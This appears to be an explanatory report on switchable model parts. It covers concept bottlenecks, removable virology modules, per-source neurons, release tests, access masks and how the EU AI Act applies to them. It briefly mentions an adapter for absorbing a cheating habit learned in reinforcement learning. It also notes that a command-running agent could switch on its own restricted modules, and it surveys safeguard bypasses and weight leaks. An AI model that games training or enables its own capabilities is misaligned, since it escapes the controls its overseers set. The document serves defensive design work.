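The developer should choose the tests and their limits before training the new checkpoint, as Duan did, because it is tempting to relax a limit once a finished model has missed it. The test items must also stay out of the training data. The limits below are my suggestions, except those from Duan and from Shire and Kim. A hospital would want stricter limits than a chat service would.

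| Test | When | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, against labels made by people | Every new checkpoint | AUC down by 0.05, or below 0.70, for any concept that operators use |
| False alarms and misses at the gate's actual threshold | Every new checkpoint, and whenever an adapter is added | Either rate doubles |
| Correction curve, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Every new checkpoint | Accuracy falls as corrections are added, or most of the former gain is gone |
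| Loss with the part on and off | Every new checkpoint, and at intervals during long training runs | With the part off, loss is clearly lower than in a filtered model with the same post-training |
| Elicitation test | The end of each training stage, and before release | The capability returns clearly faster than in that filtered model |

The last two rows include a filtered model because post-training can change how well a model predicts scientific papers for reasons unrelated to virology. For example, suppose the loss on virology papers was 2.40 with the module on and 2.60 with it off, and instruction tuning raises these to 2.62 and 2.70. If the same training raised a filtered model's loss from 2.60 to 2.82, the core's loss on virology papers is now 0.12 lower than it should be, even though its rise from 2.60 to 2.70 looks like better removal. Compute ratios don't correct for this, because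 they refer to the baseline's loss during pretraining.

For a module that restricts dangerous knowledge, a failed elicitation test should block the release, even if every other test passes. Elicitation is the only one of the five tests that can detect knowledge the model still has but doesn't show. A lower loss with the module off should also block the release, because the capability is then available without any attack. If instead the loss with the module on has risen, the handle is still safe, but the vetted laboratory gets a worse model.

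If users will correct a model's concepts, whether to release a new version depends on its correction curve. A clinic shouldn't receive a version in which a radiologist's accurate correction tends to make the grade less accurate, however good the grades are before correction. If a concept that only changes the tone or topic of a chatbot's answers fails its test, the developer can remove that control from the menu and still release the model.

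## Choosing a handle and running it in deployment

The right handle depends on what the operator wants to change. A radiologist corrects one answer at a time, while a company that withholds virology knowledge limits what groups of customers can do with its model.

| Job | Suitable handle | Labels it needs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a diagnosis | Concept bottleneck | The findings in every training image | A right correction makes the answer worse or changes nothing |
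| Withholding virology | Removable module | The subject of each text, for much of the data | The shared weights learn the subject too |
| Honouring a takedown request | NULLs' neurons for each source | The source of each document | Other sources contain the same facts, or the request matches no source |
| Removing a habit learned in reinforcement learning | Adapter that the developer deletes after training | A monitor's flags on some examples of the habit | Forms of the habit that the monitor missed stay in the model |

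Whether a handle is practical often depends on the labels it needs. Radiologists already record findings such as bone spurs, so a hospital's files may contain the labels for a bottleneck. Roland and colleagues labelled papers largely by where they came from. For example, they took virology papers from an archive of life-science research and some of the nuclear physics papers from a US Department of Energy repository. Most web pages have no such label, so a developer would need a classifier to sort them.

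To handle takedown requests, the developer has to decide before training what counts as a source. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that copyright might require one source per publisher or author, and privacy one per document. This choice affects what the developer can remove later. Suppose a newspaper repeats an exclusive story in 30 articles. If each article is a source, the story probably ends up in the backbone with other shared knowledge, so skipping all 30 masks won't remove it. If the whole newspaper is one source, the story should end up in the newspaper's own neurons, but the developer can't remove one article without removing the rest.

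An adapter meant to absorb a bad habit, such as cheating, has to be in place while the model learns the habit. A developer who notices the cheating only after reinforcement learning would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training.

Some jobs don't need a switch at all. If no customer will ever get the virology knowledge, data filtering is simpler than a module.

### One request, from login to log

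Suppose a company runs a GRAM model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. A virologist at a vetted laboratory asks why this year's flu vaccine works poorly against one strain.

1. Identity check: the service uses the login to find the person and the organisation. It ignores any claims in the prompt, such as "I work at a biosecurity laboratory".
2. Capability profile: the service looks up what each of them may use. The laboratory's contract covers virology and nuclear physics, and the virologist's own clearance covers virology and cybersecurity.
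3. Mask: with the modules in the order above, the laboratory has (1, 0, 1, 0) and the virologist (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying the two lists position by position gives (1, 0, 0, 0), so only virology is on.
4. Answer: the model runs with the core and the virology module in every layer, using the same mask for the whole prompt and answer.
5. Log: the service records the person, the profile, the mask it actually applied and the version of the model. An auditor can then search for requests where the mask did not match the profile.

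If a lookup fails, the service should run only the core. The laboratory then gets worse answers during an outage, but nobody gets access to the virology module by accident. The service should also show users which modules are on, because a model without its virology module may still answer a virology question fluently but wrongly.

Roland and colleagues connect access control to the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions that a task requires. Under this principle, a customer's administrator could turn modules off for their own staff but not add any the developer hadn't approved. Adding a module to a profile should require two people at the developer, and the permission should expire unless someone renews it. If the model works as an agent that can run commands, it must not have access to the computers that store the profiles, or it could turn on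 its own modules.

### Different profiles in one batch

Servers process many requests together because loading the weights from memory takes much of the time, and one load can serve a whole batch. The simplest way to handle different profiles is to give each its own queue, but with GRAM's 16 profiles, requests with a rare profile would either wait a long time for others with the same profile or run in very small batches.

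A mixed batch avoids this. Since a GRAM block just adds up the outputs of its parts, each request $r$ can have its own mask:

$$h_{\text{out}}^{(r)}=E_{\text{core}}\big(h_{\text{in}}^{(r)}\big)+\sum_i m_i^{(r)}E_i\big(h_{\text{in}}^{(r)}\big).$$

Suppose a batch has 64 requests, of which three have virology on and one has nuclear physics on. The server runs the core on all 64, the virology module on three and the nuclear module on one. Running every module on every request and multiplying the unwanted outputs by zero would be easier to program, but it would waste computation. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model is a tenth as wide as the core, so four of them would add 40% to the computation in the MLP blocks, and nearly all of the extra computation would be wasted.

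Sharing one core also saves memory. The four modules add about 197 million weights to that model, while five separately filtered models would have 4 billion weights in total.

Servers cache attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens and may reuse them when another request begins with the same text. Results computed with the virology module on can carry information from it, so the server must not reuse them for a customer who has the module off. If a customer loses access in the middle of a conversation, the server has to recompute the results for the conversation so far with the module off. The model can still read its earlier answers about viruses, so it is safer to start a new conversation.

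### Choosing a mask when a request has no source

A GRAM mask depends on who is asking, but a NULLs mask depends on an article's title, and a user's question has no title.

Ghosal and colleagues didn't face this problem in their tests because they knew which article each question came from, so they could look for a similar article to replace it. A deployed service would have to search with the question itself. It would convert the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, find the closest article not on the removal list, and apply that article's mask. This search would need an index of all six million articles.

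A short question is also a much weaker guide to choosing a mask than a whole article. "Who won the battle?" could match thousands of articles, and a question that compares two battles might need two masks. Turning on both would activate about 199 of these neurons per block instead of the usual 100. Using the backbone alone would avoid the need to choose an article, but the model never trained that way either. A developer would have to test these options on real questions before promising anyone a takedown.

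Users must not be able to choose the mask. If the service accepted an article's title in a request, someone could name the removed article and turn its neurons back on. The service therefore has to check the removal list after every search, whatever the user typed.

### Masking a module or deleting it

A masked module is still in the server's memory, and the service simply doesn't use it for that request. Deleting the module removes its neurons from the file and leaves an ordinary transformer with slightly narrower layers. Roland and colleagues suggest doing this before an open-weight release. The two methods protect against different threats:

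| Threat | Masked on a server | Deleted from the released copy |
|---|---|---|
| A customer tries unusual prompts | Protects | Protects |
| A fault gives a customer the wrong profile | Doesn't protect | Protects |
| Someone obtains the model's weights | Doesn't protect | Protects, unless they also obtain the module |
| Someone fine-tunes the model on virology papers | Protects if only the company can fine-tune | Doesn't protect |
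| A user pastes virology papers into the prompt | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect |

"Protects" here assumes that the core never learned the subject, which the developer has to establish with an elicitation test.

Deletion also becomes less secure if the module exists anywhere else. In the 800-million-parameter model, a module has 49.2 million weights, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. If the core is public and the virology file leaks, anyone can recombine them without retraining the model. Two customers whose copies have different modules could also combine their modules, because their cores are identical.

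A company could combine both methods by serving the general public from machines that hold only the core and keeping the modules on separate machines for vetted customers. A fault in the profile system would then not give the public access to the modules, but the company could no longer batch public requests together with those from vetted customers.

### How one developer controls access now

Anthropic already offers one model at different levels of access, but without removable modules. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

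*Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez) describes the safeguards on the original Fable 5 as a layer, separate from the weights, that Anthropic applies while the model runs. R&D World reports that the Fable 5.1 system sent flagged life-science questions to a different model, Opus 5. Safeguards of this kind need updating when someone finds a way past them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier after one such bypass prompted US export controls.

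Vetted customers are still monitored. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that customers who use Mythos must normally let the company keep data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. A service with switchable modules would need something similar, because a module that is switched on works equally well for a vaccine researcher and for a colleague who wants to misuse it.

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues argued that access tiers force a coarse choice between a fully capable model and a weaker one. That criticism is weaker now that Anthropic has separate programmes for two subjects and lets security teams apply for advanced cybersecurity capabilities on several of its models. A developer can evidently vary access by subject without storing each one in separate weights. The stronger argument for modules is that they may limit what an attacker gets after bypassing the safeguards.

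### Reasons for and against adopting modules

A prompt that gets past Fable's safeguards reaches a model with all of its virology knowledge, whereas with GRAM the same prompt would reach a model that lacks much of it. A developer can also combine modules with its classifiers, so that an attacker has to overcome both. The argument for modules is even stronger for a developer that publishes its weights, because outsiders can leave off a separate classifier but can't turn on a module the developer didn't release.

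Switching a module off affects every question about its subject, including harmless ones. A student who asks how an RNA virus copies itself would get a worse answer, whereas a good classifier would let the question through. Anthropic points out that it is hard to make classifiers and refusals robust without making the model worse at harmless requests, but modules have this problem too. They are therefore better suited to knowledge that few legitimate users need, such as specialised laboratory methods, than to a whole field.

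The engineering is also difficult. The developer has to label and route every batch, and give each group of weights its own optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates. Mistakes are easy to make in such a system, as GRAM's researchers found when gradients from general text got mixed into their modules' updates. They tested GRAM on models in which every token uses the same core. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which would need a modified design. Roland and colleagues accept that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

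Modules are inflexible too. The developer must choose the subjects before pretraining, so if another subject turns out to be dangerous a year later, there is no module to turn off. The developer could add a classifier for it much sooner than a new module. Roland and colleagues criticize classifiers and refusals for needing retuning with every release, but modules would also need retesting with every release, in every profile that customers use.

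The largest GRAM model's compute ratio on general text is 0.96, and losing 4% of a leading model's training compute is expensive. Anthropic is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as many that assess people's creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

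- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, using the tools available
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

All of these duties concern the system as a whole. Article 14 doesn't mention weights, concepts or modules, and the text doesn't require a provider to make a model's internal parts readable or switchable. A radiologist who can replace the computer's arthritis grade with a different one can already override the output. The provider may build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the organisation that uses it to carry out, or both.

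A concept bottleneck could still help a provider comply, because it lets the radiologist interpret the grade and intervene before accepting it. It might also worsen over-reliance if the list of findings looks more complete than it is. A virology module has little to do with Article 14, since restricting what customers can get from a model doesn't help anyone oversee a particular decision. The act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and containing information about viruses does not by itself make a chatbot a high-risk system.

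Article 14 does not apply yet. Under an amendment signed by the Council of the EU (2026) and Parliament, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay should allow time for the necessary standards, which may give more detail on how to comply.

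Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Rebuilding an older x-ray grader around a concept bottleneck after August 2028 might therefore bring it under Article 14 for the first time.
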